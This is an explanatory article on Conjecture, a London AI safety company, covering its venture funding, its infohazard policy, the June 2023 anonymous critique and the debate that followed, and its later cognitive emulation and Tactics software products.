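# Conjecture's venture funding, its turn to products, and the debate over for-profit AI safety

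## How Conjecture was founded, funded and led toward products, 2020 to spring 2023

Conjecture was an artificial intelligence (AI) safety company in London. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it to research alignment, or how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and planned to fund the research by selling software. In 2022 they took venture capital (VC), money that investors give a young company for a share of its ownership, hoping for a large gain later. Leahy announced in March 2026 that the project was ending.

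EA funders, the donors and investors of the effective altruism movement, paid for much of the AI safety work of 2022. The movement's members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. One worry about selling AI products instead is that a product can make AI in general more powerful, or attract money for doing so, even if its makers want neither. People in the field call this a capabilities externality. They fear it partly because it adds to race dynamics, the competition that leads AI developers to move faster and take less care than they otherwise would. In June 2023 anonymous critics published a long argument against Conjecture, based partly on this worry. The founders had already faced it in the company's first week in public, and some of their answers date from an earlier project.

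### EleutherAI

Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, a collective of volunteer researchers that formed on the chat service Discord in July 2020. In *Episode 3* of the Open Source Initiative's podcast series on AI and open-source software, Leahy said he was stuck at home in the pandemic, chatting with other hobbyists about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had built on an unprecedented scale. When he suggested that it would be fun to make one, someone replied, "This, but unironically." Leahy, Black and Leo Gao became EleutherAI's founding members. Alfour, by contrast, had been chief executive of Marigold, a firm of more than thirty people that developed core software for the cryptocurrency Tezos.

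The project had started as a joke, but the volunteers came to have a serious reason for it. Training a large model is a large one-time expense, while running experiments on the finished model costs orders of magnitude less. If volunteers paid for the training and gave the model away, academics and safety researchers with small budgets could study it. The main obstacle was getting enough computing power, which sponsors provided. EleutherAI trained its first models on specialised chips that Google lent through a programme for academic research. Later, CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, let the volunteers train on new hardware in exchange for help testing and debugging it. They used it to train GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which EleutherAI released on 10 February 2022.

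CoreWeave also used EleutherAI's models to sell a paid text-generation service, so Leahy and Black had seen a commercial sponsor's interests at close range before they ever met a venture capitalist. (Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, recruited from the same community.)

In defending the release of EleutherAI's models, Leahy told the Open Source Initiative that nearly all the damage from GPT-3 came when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed that such a model was possible. Any government that wanted one could buy a supercomputer, he argued, so giving researchers smaller and weaker versions added little danger. He also said that EleutherAI would have withheld a model far beyond anything in existence. He thought it acceptable to follow the frontier but dangerous to advance it, and he carried that distinction over to Conjecture.

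### The case for a company

Conjecture was incorporated on 9 March 2022, according to Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a digest of filings at the British companies register. Leahy said it had been in the making for close to a year by then. Conjecture (2022) introduced itself in a post on 8 April, calling a for-profit company "with products on the market" the best option its founders had considered.

The founders argued that a company with something to sell can raise investment quickly and still leave its researchers a good deal of freedom. If it appeals to many investors, they said, it can choose those who support its mission, and with their backing it can offer alignment researchers security for the years that a new idea may need. They added that they kept complete control of the company.

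The middle step of the argument is the most important, and whether it holds depends on the market. A founder can choose sympathetic investors only while investors are offering more money than the company needs. That was true of AI start-ups in the spring of 2022, but it would not necessarily be true in a second or third round.

The next day Adam Shimi, who worked at Conjecture, posted *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022) to open a question session on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and argue. Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, asked why the company wanted products at all. He said that EA money seemed abundant, that products take a lot of work to build and maintain, and that profitable ones are especially likely to speed up a race.

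Leahy answered each point. On money, he said that the founders had wanted an investment of about eight digits, all at once, for an unproven team with unusual research ideas, and that EA funders did not generally write such cheques. He had also found that they imposed far heavier hurdles and conditions than Silicon Valley investors did, which surprised some of his colleagues. He thought VC was the most likely path for a company that wanted to "scale to a billion dollars as fast as possible" while its founders kept as much control as they could. Elsewhere in adamShimi's thread, he said the goal was to be able, within five years, to turn a billion dollars into many teams of three to ten people, each pursuing a separate bet on alignment.

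He said that a largely separate team would build ordinary subscription software on top of Conjecture's internal models, so product work would not compete much with research. As for the race, he thought a company could earn large profits without building better models, because existing ones already made so many products possible.

He called the whole strategy contingent and said Conjecture would change course if two large EA funders, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, contracted it for $200 million a year of alignment work. His remark is useful for judging the later history because it means the founders regarded products only as a source of money.

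They had not yet decided what to sell. In replies to readers, they mentioned access to useful models, tools for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network) and complete software services. In a footnote to the announcement, they promised to ask many researchers about the risks before any release.

### The promise about the frontier

Conjecture undertook to "train and study state-of-the-art models without pushing the capabilities frontier". The founders were promising to train models close in capability to the best then in existence, without surpassing them. Leahy gave three reasons for training models in-house when, by his account, the nonprofit Redwood Research relied on public ones. He said that full control over training makes for better experiments, and that some of the properties worth studying may appear only in models near the frontier, most of which are private.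 He also said that such models would help Conjecture make better products.

The third reason made commerce part of the plan for training models from the start. Conjecture's promise allowed it to compete in the race but not to lead it, and Leahy wrote in the same session that "keeping up with the pace" would be more than enough for new products. Because the frontier moves, a company that means to stay just behind it has to spend more each year.

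One reader quoted Conjecture's website, which described it as "an artificial general intelligence company", and asked how it would prove to other developers that it was not competing with them. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) Leahy called the website's wording overzealous and said it would change. He knew of no reliable way to show that Conjecture was not competing, beyond public statements and consistent conduct, and he asked for suggestions.

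An infohazard is knowledge that does harm by spreading. Conjecture's infohazard policy kept research private unless a review cleared it, because some findings could speed up dangerous AI. Leahy expected such findings to come up in ordinary work. Someone trying to make a model more obedient or easier to understand might find a trick that makes it five times more efficient. He wanted secrecy to be the default because publication cannot be undone. He also wanted researchers to be able to ask for secrecy without hurting their standing. He had heard that safety staff at DeepMind met resistance when they wanted to hold back a paper on training models more efficiently.

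Leahy applied the policy in the question session too. When someone asked why Conjecture expected today's interpretability tools to work on more general systems, he replied that the explanation might itself be hazardous and would have to be reviewed first. A later request for the outcome of that review got no reply in the thread.

Conjecture published the full policy in July 2022 and made it binding on every employee. It named Leahy as coordinator, with access to all secrets and private projects. The June 2023 critics understood that Leahy, as chief executive, or a majority of the owners could overturn the policy. The policy deals with ideas that spread through publication. Reviewing papers would not catch the effect of a product that sells well, which can draw rivals and investors into AI without revealing any research results.

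### Who paid, and who could vote

The founders named seven backers in April 2022: Nat Friedman, formerly chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub; the investor Daniel Gross; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos; Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The venture firm Plural also invested, through its partner Ian Hogarth. It gave the commercial reason that people would rather use safer models, other things being equal, so alignment "will likely become a key feature of advanced AI systems". On that view customers will pay for safety, which gives investors and researchers a shared interest in it. The founders' own plan did not depend on this, since an unrelated software tool could fund research just as well.

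The June 2023 critics estimated that Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, while websites that collect data on start-ups give totals of $25 million or more. No primary source confirms either figure. The announcement does not include a sum, and Plural does not disclose the size of its stake.

Endole's summary of Conjecture's accounts reports that total liabilities fell by £20.76 million during 2024, to £376,000, which puts them at about £21.1 million a year earlier. Cash fell by only £4.8 million that year, so the company cannot have paid off the rest from its bank account. Investors may plausibly have put in money that counted as debt until it turned into shares. At the exchange rate of the time, £21.1 million was about $27 million, close to the higher funding totals, and the lower and higher totals could both be right if more money arrived after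 2022. But this is an inference from a summary that also counts only one shareholder, which fits badly with outside investment in shares.

Leahy told readers in April 2022 that the founders held a supermajority of the voting shares and meant to keep it indefinitely, even if the company one day sold shares to the public. He held the only seat on the board, with a triple vote in case the board grew. By April 2023, according to Endole, Black was also a director. The critics believed that venture capitalists owned around a third of the company. If both accounts were right, investors could not have ordered the founders to do anything, even by acting together.

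Investors without voting control can still matter a great deal to a company, because it may need to raise more money within a few years. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Conjecture's books. Suppose that 22 people, about the size of the staff in mid-2023, cost $200,000 each per year in pay, taxes and office space. At that total of $4.4 million a year, $10 million would last about 27 months before any spending on computing. With another $2 million a year for computing, it would last about 19 months. Cash fell by about $6 million in 2024, according to Endole's figures, and the company ended that year with 21 employees, so the assumed spending is probably not extravagant.

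A company in that position has to start looking for its next round well before the money runs out, which means within a year or so of closing the last one. Its founders can refuse any investor's request, but they still need someone to buy the next batch of shares. New investors will ask what the company has achieved and notice whether the existing ones are putting in more. The founders know this and can plan for it, so investors can influence them without making threats. Asked when his investors would require a profit, Leahy replied that they were looking for progress more than profitability, and that settling on one main product so early would be unwise even from their point of view. Conjecture therefore had time before it needed to make a profit, but its founders could expect to need evidence of progress for the next round.

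### The attempt to raise charitable money

Charitable funders provide the clearest case of funders without votes shaping Conjecture's work. During 2022 the company tried to raise a large sum from EA funders. Its staff spent a month in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many safety researchers and grantmakers had gathered, and as many as eleven of them a day worked from an office that the safety community shared. In August the company exchanged plans and documents with the team of the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund built on Bankman-Fried's fortune, and with about fifteen of its regrantors, who had budgets to award on the fund's behalf. Conjecture later described these talks as a deeper audit than almost any other safety organisation had gone through.

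According to the June 2023 critics, Conjecture sought a series B (a start-up's second major round of investment) from EA-aligned investors so that it could become an alignment research organisation. They reported that the round "largely failed" and that Conjecture received far less EA money than it had asked for. Conjecture objected that the critics had drawn on confidential discussions from August. The critics denied this for all but a couple of details. Conjecture did not dispute the outcome, but this is weak evidence that the report was accurate, because the company declined to answer the critique line by line.

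Conjecture's own account supports this. In November 2022, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Conjecture*, reviewed the first eight months. They wrote that courting the established alignment funders, none of whom had a vote, had taken much longer than expected and used up senior staff's time. Worse, for a few months they had steered their research toward what funders would find easy to read and judge, which slowed it down.

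In the review, the founders also criticised their research, writing that most of the company's efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They had proposed a new basic unit for describing what neural networks represent, but judged its practical use negligible so far. They said that an essay treating language models as simulators of many possible characters was popular, but that experienced researchers had got little from it. Refine, an incubator for independent researchers, had failed to produce radically new research agendas, and they would not repeat it soon. Publishing such criticism could hurt a company that is looking for money, which counts in favour of the founders' honesty about their results.

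Conjecture wrote in its review that money for alignment was too scarce to support ambitious growth, "even before factoring in recent events". FTX's bankruptcy less than two weeks earlier had also ended the Future Fund. Conjecture said that in hindsight it should have started on products sooner and concentrated more on venture capital. In the copy of the review on its own website, Conjecture (2022) announced a product team and a separately branded arm called Lemma Labs, which would build many quick demonstrations, test them with outside users and see which caught on. The company repeated that it would not build models beyond the state of the art for the sake of products.

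Conjecture's plan had included both products and VC since its first announcement. Critics later wrote that the failed round had caused a pivot toward VC, but the change was smaller than "pivot" suggests. Products moved earlier in the plan. In April, Leahy had expected products to be "easy" because AI was advancing so fast, and had put them off until the company had its infrastructure and models. By November, the company needed products to grow at all.

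Ben Pace, who helped to run the Bay Area office where Conjecture's staff had worked, replied under the post by Leahy and colleagues that selling products sounded "potentially like the beginning of the end". He thought everyone should avoid adding to the hype about AI or proving how profitable it can be. This is a capabilities externality that comes from market success itself, whichever model the product uses. He also guessed that Conjecture would need three to five years of concentrated effort to become clearly profitable, and that it would lose its focus on alignment during that time. He could imagine an ethical version, in which the company sold a tool to a small market, kept AI out of the branding, and earned only what the research needed. He admitted that he did not know what he would do in the founders' place if rich donors would not pay, and he found the team far more competent than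 he had expected.

### Verbalize

Conjecture released its first product, Verbalize, in early 2023. It was an online service for individual users that turned recorded speech into text. The critics found it easy to use but, as far as they could tell, no more powerful than free alternatives such as OpenAI's Whisper, though they knew of no detailed test. Several established companies already sold transcription. The critics date the end of Conjecture's first research agenda to November 2022. In February 2023 the company announced its replacement, cognitive emulation, a plan to build bounded AI systems that reason in steps people can follow.

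Conjecture kept its April 2022 promise with Verbalize, a transcription tool of ordinary quality that did not push the capabilities frontier and seems unlikely to have started a rush of investment. Verbalize was also close to the modest product Pace had described, but he had wanted a market the company could dominate, and the transcription market was crowded.

Leahy's assurance that products would not compete with research had held up less well. The critics estimated that about a third of the staff were working on products by June 2023. At the salary assumed above, those staff would cost nearly $1.5 million a year. Even if none of them would otherwise have done alignment research, the money could have paid alignment researchers instead. Verbalize had been on sale for a few months by then, and the critics had yet to see signs of commercial success.

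## The June 2023 critique and the replies to it

The estimates of Conjecture's product staff and sales come from *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), which two anonymous authors published on 12 June under the name Omega. They posted it on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, and on LessWrong, a related site where many alignment researchers write. One author was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience. The other, who did most of the writing, had no technical background but knew the effective altruism community. Their series covered safety organisations that had received more than $10 million a year and had faced little outside scrutiny. Conjecture was the second, after Redwood Research.

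Omega sent Conjecture a draft before publication. The company's leaders called it a "hit piece" and said that Omega had described private conversations too vaguely for them to respond. Omega replied that more than 90% of the post came from public information and the authors' own views. The authors had formed some of those views in private conversations, so the figure does not separate public evidence from private. Readers can check the argument about profit, which uses almost nothing confidential, but not the reports of what Leahy told investors, because Omega's sources asked for confidentiality.

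### Why investors would want a profit

Omega doubted the founders' claim that a company could both raise investment quickly and keep its freedom. To keep raising money, a company has to impress investors with results, and it usually gives them voting shares and often board seats. As far as Omega knew, many of Conjecture's backers had little interest in alignment. Conjecture would therefore need a path to profit before it could raise more.

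The point about control hardly applied to Conjecture because its founders held most of the votes, as Omega acknowledged. The point about the next round applies to nearly any start-up that spends more than it earns. Omega had to assume that the investors would want profit and not be content with good alignment research.

A commenter whom others in the thread called Marius challenged that assumption. Marius asked whether Omega had talked to the investors and how it knew that they would not support a company doing mostly safety work. Marius had not talked to them either, but understood from current and former staff that Conjecture had managed to choose investors who cared about catastrophic risks. Another commenter, Rohin, replied that it was reasonable to start by assuming that venture capitalists want profit. He added that if Conjecture's staff disagreed with Omega's sources, somebody was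 wrong, and he saw no strong reason to think it was Omega.

Marius then argued, more persuasively, that people who invest their own money often do so partly for ideological reasons, and that as far as Marius knew, every investor in Conjecture had understood what the company was for. But sources contradicted one another, and Marius did not claim to know who was right. Rohin ended by calling both positions reasonable. Omega explained that it did not think these investors were unusually bad, only that they would put profit first. Its example was Nat Friedman, who had expressed scepticism about AI safety and argued strongly for open-source software, an odd match for a company that kept its research secret by default.

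The list of backers partly supports Marius's view. Most were wealthy individuals, who can accept a poor return if they like the cause, whereas a venture firm such as Plural has to answer to the people whose money it manages. But Omega was worried about the next round, and Conjecture could not count on finding many more such individuals. It had already lost Sam Bankman-Fried, the backer with the clearest ties to effective altruism, when FTX went bankrupt.

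### Whether a good product would speed up the race

Omega shared Ben Pace's worry about proving that AI makes money. If Conjecture found a profitable product, Omega expected more investment in the whole field to follow. It thought this would be less harmful than advancing the models directly, as OpenAI did, but gave no figures for the size of the effect.

One commenter asked whether there was any evidence for this effect, such as Anthropic's existence bringing OpenAI more money. (Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which also trains large language models.) The commenter suggested that competition might slow progress. Training a leading model takes a great deal of capital, and when several firms pursue the same investors, each gets less. Cheap or free rival models also reduce the profit each firm can expect, so investors may invest less. The commenter did not know which view the evidence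 supported. Both could be right, since a successful product could draw new investors into AI while competition left each developer with a smaller share of the money.

For Conjecture, the effect was probably small, because ChatGPT had been public for more than six months and its popularity was far better evidence that AI could sell than anything a 22-person company was likely to produce.

Conjecture's leaders thought Omega had misunderstood what drove the race. They wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "because they want to", not because investors or the market demanded it. They argued that anyone who wanted to slow the race should push for a ban and oppose those companies. Omega replied that it was worried about the large labs but was still worried about Conjecture.

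Even if the leaders were right about motives, a company that wants to build superintelligence has to pay for it, largely with investors' money. As evidence against Anthropic, the leaders cited a fundraising pitch deck that described a plan to train a model orders of magnitude larger than its competitors' models. If investors' money lets such companies go faster, a product that attracts investment to AI can do some harm without changing anyone's motives.

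### Whether competition would push Conjecture to the frontier

Omega also argued that a competitor could probably copy any promising product, and might improve on it by renting a stronger model from OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to train state-of-the-art models itself or rent them from a competitor, adding to that competitor's revenue. Omega allowed for exceptions, such as a product that was technically hard to build or that ran well enough on Conjecture's own models, but saw no reason to think Verbalize was one of them.

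Omega was right that OpenAI rented out its models and that Verbalize had rivals. Its prediction that Conjecture would have only two options is weaker. A company that loses one market can try another. It can also use a free model, as a transcription service could use Whisper, without training one or paying OpenAI. Customers also pay for features that do not depend on having the strongest model. One commenter, who had not tried Verbalize, noticed from its website that it seemed to tell speakers apart. Whisper did not do this by itself, and the commenter remembered it as very annoying to add.

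Renting models would probably do little damage. If a small company earned $5 million a year from a product and spent a fifth of it on OpenAI's models, OpenAI would receive $1 million, which would not make much difference to its research.

Training state-of-the-art models would matter more, but Conjecture could not afford it without raising far more money. Stability AI had raised $100 million for research and training large models, about ten times what Omega estimated Conjecture had raised. A successful product would lead Conjecture to train such models only if a rival outdid it with a stronger model and Conjecture then stayed in the market, chose to train its own model rather than rent one, and found someone to pay for it. If each of these four steps had an even chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen. These odds are made up, but a prediction that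 depends on all four steps deserves much less confidence than a prediction of any one of them.

Omega also described a shorter route to the frontier, one that didn't depend on Conjecture's products succeeding. It thought the company might get stuck on products and then turn to larger models in the hope of better results, and it called this likely given the company's past actions.

This reflected a general suspicion of safety-minded companies. Omega described OpenAI as perhaps the worst example of an organisation that presents itself as concerned with safety but ends up mainly advancing capabilities, and it had similar concerns about Anthropic. It concluded that people should expect the same of a for-profit Conjecture unless the company had a clear and detailed plan to avoid it. But predictions based on famous cases tend to be too pessimistic, because companies that grew large by building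 powerful models are much better known than those that stayed small.

### EleutherAI and Stability AI

Omega's main evidence about Leahy's own record concerned EleutherAI. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, had been active on EleutherAI's Discord server and recruited much of his first team there. Stability AI credited EleutherAI with supporting the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and the language model StableLM in April 2023. Stability AI also employed key EleutherAI staff and supplied much of the group's computing power. When EleutherAI set up a nonprofit, Leahy and Mostaque both sat on the board. Mostaque said in February 2023 that EleutherAI had "basically split into two", with the capabilities people at Stability AI and the alignment people at Conjecture.

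According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, Leahy had hoped to help safety researchers but had instead helped create another company that called itself an AGI lab. Several people, including Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, had privately warned that an open-source collective would be hard to control. Omega thought EleutherAI's sponsors had mostly wanted access to powerful models, and suspected that the group produced so little alignment research partly because it wanted to please them. Omega saw a very similar strategy at Conjecture, which had hired quickly before it had results and had taken money from people with other aims. Friedman had supported both organisations.

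Omega gave good evidence that the two organisations were closely connected. It is less clear how much difference EleutherAI made. Mostaque might have found engineers elsewhere, and Omega itself wrote that it did not know of many algorithmic advances by Stability AI. It also acknowledged that academics had used EleutherAI's models for valuable safety research.

EleutherAI also had no shareholders, so this isn't really a story about them. Its openness made it easy for an outsider to build on its work and hire its people, which Conjecture's secrecy made harder. The sponsors' influence is the part most relevant to a company with investors, but Omega only suspected it. Omega said it felt better about Conjecture than about the early EleutherAI, because Conjecture existed to do alignment research.

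### What Leahy told investors

Omega's most damaging claim was that Leahy described the company differently to different people. An experienced safety researcher recalled him saying that he would tell investors Conjecture was very interested in making products, when its main focus was safety. Omega later added that several sources had said the same about the company's pitches. Some had spoken directly to investors, and others to Conjecture leaders who took part in the negotiations.

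Staff had given Marius the opposite impression, saying that Leahy was very direct about wanting to reduce the risk of human extinction. Omega then clarified that it thought investors had come away believing that Conjecture was primarily about products. It did not think the company had hidden its alignment plans, which were public.

This more modest version is easier to believe. Leahy could not have concealed much, because anyone considering an investment could have read his April 2022 statement that products would pay for research. He could have changed the emphasis, as people raising money often do. Emphasis mattered more in Conjecture's case because products and research competed for the same money. Investors who thought they were funding a software business would eventually ask how it was doing, and donors who thought they were funding research would object if research came second.

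Another commenter, who had been thinking of writing a critical post, listed the same complaint first. The commenter gave no separate evidence about the pitches, but reported high staff turnover and said that most of the interpretability team had left after Leahy moved them to cognitive emulation. A current employee replied that they enjoyed working at Conjecture, as did all six colleagues they had asked. Those colleagues still worked there and were answering a co-worker, so their answers are not very strong evidence. Someone who had recently left also recommended working there.

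Omega had further doubts about Leahy's reliability. As a student in 2019, Leahy had claimed to have reproduced GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, and then admitted that he had tested his version badly. He had also gone from running an open collective to enforcing one of the strictest secrecy policies in the field, so Omega would not rely on that policy lasting under commercial pressure. One reader thought it unfair to hold a change of mind against him, especially one in favour of caution. Omega replied that Leahy had switched between extremes with no substantial new evidence and little public explanation.

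### What Omega wanted Conjecture to do

Omega asked for a written plan for how Conjecture would serve both investors and safety researchers, and wanted both groups to review it. It also suggested springing governance, a rule that moves voting control of a company to an independent board after a set trigger, such as a certain amount of investment or signs that AGI is close. The existing owners would keep their financial stake.

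Such a rule would have addressed a gap in Conjecture's governance. Leahy's voting control protected the company from its investors, but nobody could hold him to its promises if he changed his mind. An independent board could stop him from training a larger model, but it would need money to pay the staff as much as he did. The triggers could also cause trouble, because a company might do harm while still below the investment threshold, and someone would have to decide what counts as a sign of AGI, which people disagree about.

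Omega considered Conjecture's structure notably worse than OpenAI's, in which a nonprofit controlled the commercial company. One commenter called the comparison absurd. The commenter wrote that OpenAI's structure had not stopped it from becoming a for-profit company when its leaders saw they could make money, and that Conjecture at least had an infohazard policy. Omega pointed out that the policy had no legal force.

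The critique also advised against giving Conjecture more money until the company had dealt with these concerns, and said EA funders should insist on better governance. One reason it gave was that Conjecture had produced weak research with about $10 million, while Redwood had done better work with similar funding. Marius objected that Conjecture was pursuing long shots, and that funders should judge such a team partly by how it reacts to early failures. Omega answered that $10 million and a staff of twenty were a lot to support on speculation alone. Conjecture's leaders agreed that the research had been weak.

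The advice on funding creates a problem for Omega's own argument, because if charitable donors stay away, a company like Conjecture becomes more dependent on the investors whose influence Omega feared. Donors could avoid this by making a firm offer of funding with conditions, so that the founders would gain something by giving up control.

Omega conceded that Conjecture contributed far less to race dynamics than OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic was much bigger, was growing faster and had sold more. Omega still recommended jobs on OpenAI's and Anthropic's alignment teams over jobs at Conjecture, and Conjecture's leaders complained about this. Omega did advise against joining the capabilities teams, but if Plural's Ian Hogarth was right that customers prefer safer models, alignment researchers also help a company sell its models.

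In the comments, Omega listed some things that would improve its opinion of Leahy, including a solid plan for balancing profit and safety and an acknowledgement of his part in the rise of Stability AI. The reply from Conjecture's leaders contained neither, but they offered to debate their strategy with anyone in public and proposed that every AI organisation answer a questionnaire about its safety plans. Omega said it had no time for a public debate.

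### The objection to anonymity

Several readers objected to Omega's methods. TheAthenians asked why it was writing critiques instead of balanced evaluations, and said that anonymous people looking for faults made the community feel hostile. JWS thought that the confidential sources reduced parts of the dispute to one side's word against the other's. JWS argued that anonymity made this worse because the authors could not use whatever trust they had earned in the field to vouch for claims that nobody could check.

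In a separate post, another reader asked Omega to disclose its authors' funding, employers and conflicts of interest. The authors had warned readers not to assume they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. The reader suggested that a small panel of trusted people could examine these interests without revealing anyone's name. Someone pointed out that this reader had apparently created a new account just to criticise Omega, and took this as a sign that people had good reason to fear speaking openly.

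Omega said that signing the posts would be professionally unwise and that it wanted protection from retaliation. It also argued that organisations already publicise their strengths, while people who point out weaknesses get little reward. Anonymity does little to weaken its reasoning about profit, which readers can judge without knowing who wrote it. The story about Leahy's pitches depends more on trust, and a panel like the one the reader proposed could have helped with that.

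Omega revised the critique both before and after publication. In response to Conjecture, it softened the tone, removed a private conversation about research priorities and the details of the company's growth plans, and made clearer that Leahy had admitted his GPT-2 mistake. Between 14 and 16 June it added the example of springing governance and encouraged readers to ask other people about Conjecture and draw their own conclusions. It also replaced its advice against working at Conjecture with a recommendation to prefer most other safety organisations. Marius, who had thought the original advice needed much stronger evidence, had by then partly changed his mind. Rohin had argued that negative recommendations should not have to meet a higher standard than positive ones, since every organisation has an incentive to recommend itself and will correct its critics' mistakes.

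The non-technical author later wrote that the reception had been much more critical than expected, and regretted not explaining the series' purpose at the start. Omega planned to write about Anthropic next, which would have tested the same argument on a company with far more to sell. Omega's LessWrong profile lists only an introduction to the series and the posts on Redwood and Conjecture.

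## Conjecture's later products and its end, 2023 to 2026

Cognitive emulation, or CoEm, began as a safety proposal and became the thing Conjecture tried to sell.

### Systems with known limits

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, a post of 25 February 2023, proposed building bounded systems, whose abilities and limits are known to their makers in advance. Developers of large language models instead train a network with more data and computing power and then find out what it can do. People were still discovering new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release. A developer who works this way may not notice when a harmless series of models becomes dangerous.

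Conjecture used "Magic" to mean computation that works although nobody understands how. It wanted to use as little Magic as possible and to keep track of where it did so. It modeled this approach on the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors except in sections the programmer has marked "unsafe".

CoEm systems would copy human reasoning without copying the brain's cells. Conjecture wanted a program that was "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Each step could run on a neural network or ordinary code, as long as nothing unexpected happened inside it. As a test, the company suggested that replacing people in an organisation with CoEms should not much change how the organisation behaves. Laws and institutions assume that everyone has roughly human abilities, so they should still work for systems that stay within that range.

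The company did not claim that this would fully solve alignment. It hoped that careful users would apply bounded systems to the harder remaining research, and warned that malicious users could still do great harm with them.

### A small task, step by step

In Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the company described programs that show their work in plain language, so that users can read and correct each step. An invented example shows how this might work. A shop refunds unused goods if the customer writes within 30 days of delivery. On 3 May a customer emails to return a kettle. The shop could give a large model the email and the rules and ask for a decision. A program in the style of CoEm would split the job up:

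1. A small language model finds the order number in the email.
2. Ordinary code looks up the delivery date, which is 1 April.
3. Code counts the days since then and gets 32.
4. A language model decides whether the customer has used the kettle, and may answer only yes, no or unclear.
5. Code applies the shop's rules, refuses the refund because 32 is more than 30, and records the reason. If the email had arrived in time but the model had answered "unclear", the code would have passed the case to an employee.

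Only steps 1 and 4 contain Magic, and the shop can test each of them on old emails. If the shop extends the limit to 45 days, someone changes one number. The program is also bounded, since it can only handle refunds.

Businesses might pay for CoEm because they can check it and rely on it. In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) called it "the AI businesses actually want to buy". He wrote that a CoEm might be a worse poet than GPT-4 but would carry out ten simple tasks in order every time without a mistake.

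That is a demanding standard because errors accumulate. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, ten steps are all right about 90% of the time, and a hundred steps only about 37% of the time. Leahy wrote that Conjecture's building blocks worked with "perfect accuracy", which would solve the problem, but he gave no test results. Ordinary code can come close to that standard, but it is much harder to meet with a language model that has to interpret customers' emails.

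Refunds are also an easy case because the shop has already written down its rules. Nobody can write down every step a good scientist takes in choosing an experiment, so for work like that, either people must learn to explain far more of their thinking or the program must rely on more Magic.

### The missing details

Conjecture said it would share few technical details because other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. This fit its infohazard policy, but it left outsiders unable to judge whether Conjecture had a method. One reader of *Cognitive Emulation* on LessWrong wrote that it "sounds like a wish to me, not like a research agenda". Others asked for a concrete research path. The plan reminded Omega of process-based supervision, in which people judge an AI system by the steps it takes as well as by its results.

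Several readers doubted that CoEm could compete. One said it resembled the approaches to AI that came before deep learning and worked far less well. Conjecture partly agreed, calling its path slower and comparing it to Deep Blue, a chess computer that took a lot of specialised human work and was much weaker than the later AlphaZero. Another reader asked how an uncompetitive system would find users, and whether the plan depended on lawmakers banning the alternatives.

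Commenters also questioned the safety of CoEms. One pointed out that a system built from several components is not automatically understandable, so its makers would have to show that each design is. Another noted that CoEms might run very fast and in many copies, in which case limiting what one system can do would not limit what thousands could do together.

One commenter lowered their expectations of Conjecture, arguing that other researchers could use its interpretability work whatever happened to the company, whereas CoEm would matter only if Conjecture were extraordinarily successful. Another replied that such long shots were worth trying and that the field tends to neglect them. The first commenter's point is more troubling for a company that keeps its methods secret, because others have little to build on if it closes.

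### From safety plan to programming tool

In April 2022 Leahy had said that a largely separate team would make ordinary software to pay for research. With CoEm, the research was supposed to become the product. This could reduce competition for staff between research and product work, but it also gave the company a financial reason to prefer research that customers would like. The idea for CoEm probably did not come from looking for something to sell, since Leahy said it began in the late summer of 2022, before the company decided to start on products sooner.

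By February 2024, he wrote, Conjecture was "all in on CoEm". Its staff broke tasks into basic operations, which they built from language models and ordinary software. They trained existing models further for particular purposes (fine-tuning) and used artificially generated training material (synthetic data).

The company gave a much fuller description that December in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), which argued that developers should treat AI as a software engineering problem. The roadmap presented Tactics, an online platform for building AI programs, and CTAC, a programming language to go with it. In the roadmap's example, a single line of code prompted a language model to name a random fluffy mammal. Tactics turned the line into a working online service and handled the database, user accounts and servers.

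Tactics was the first of five phases, and cognitive emulation was the last. Leahy and Alfour said they had already done a fair amount of work on it, but described the final phase as partly speculation. They started with servers and databases because Conjecture's researchers had lost more time to that kind of work than to a lack of ideas. The researchers had also tried to build a writing assistant and a search engine for their own use, but got stuck turning experiments into working products.

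That made Tactics useful to almost anyone building an AI application. A customer could use it to break a task into readable steps, or to send one vague instruction to a large model, which CoEm was designed to avoid. The safety benefit depended mostly on later phases, in which people would review programs before, during and after each run.

Leahy and Alfour also gave Voyager, a research system that inspired them, as an example of how readable steps can go wrong. Voyager used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft by writing and reusing small programs. Some were sensible, such as one for making a chest. Later ones were cluttered and overlapping, including a second version of a program for mining exactly five pieces of coal ore. A person can read any one of these programs, but a library of thousands would be hard to understand as a whole.

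### Whose models, and which customers

Tactics let customers switch between model providers and manage their access keys. Leahy and Alfour did not name the providers, but the platform clearly relied at least partly on other companies' language models.

Conjecture also had its own models. While hiring in late 2022, it said it developed large models in-house. *Conjecture careers*, an undated company profile on the jobs site Wellfound, describes large internal models that the company used to build products. Leahy listed "state of the art language models" among the achievements of its first two years, but did not give their size or compare them with others.

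By December 2024 a lack of money was limiting this work. Leahy and Alfour wanted to train a language model on general patterns without facts, then add facts one at a time and check what it learned from each. They wrote that this was too expensive, asked readers for funding, and said they were concentrating on fine-tuning instead.

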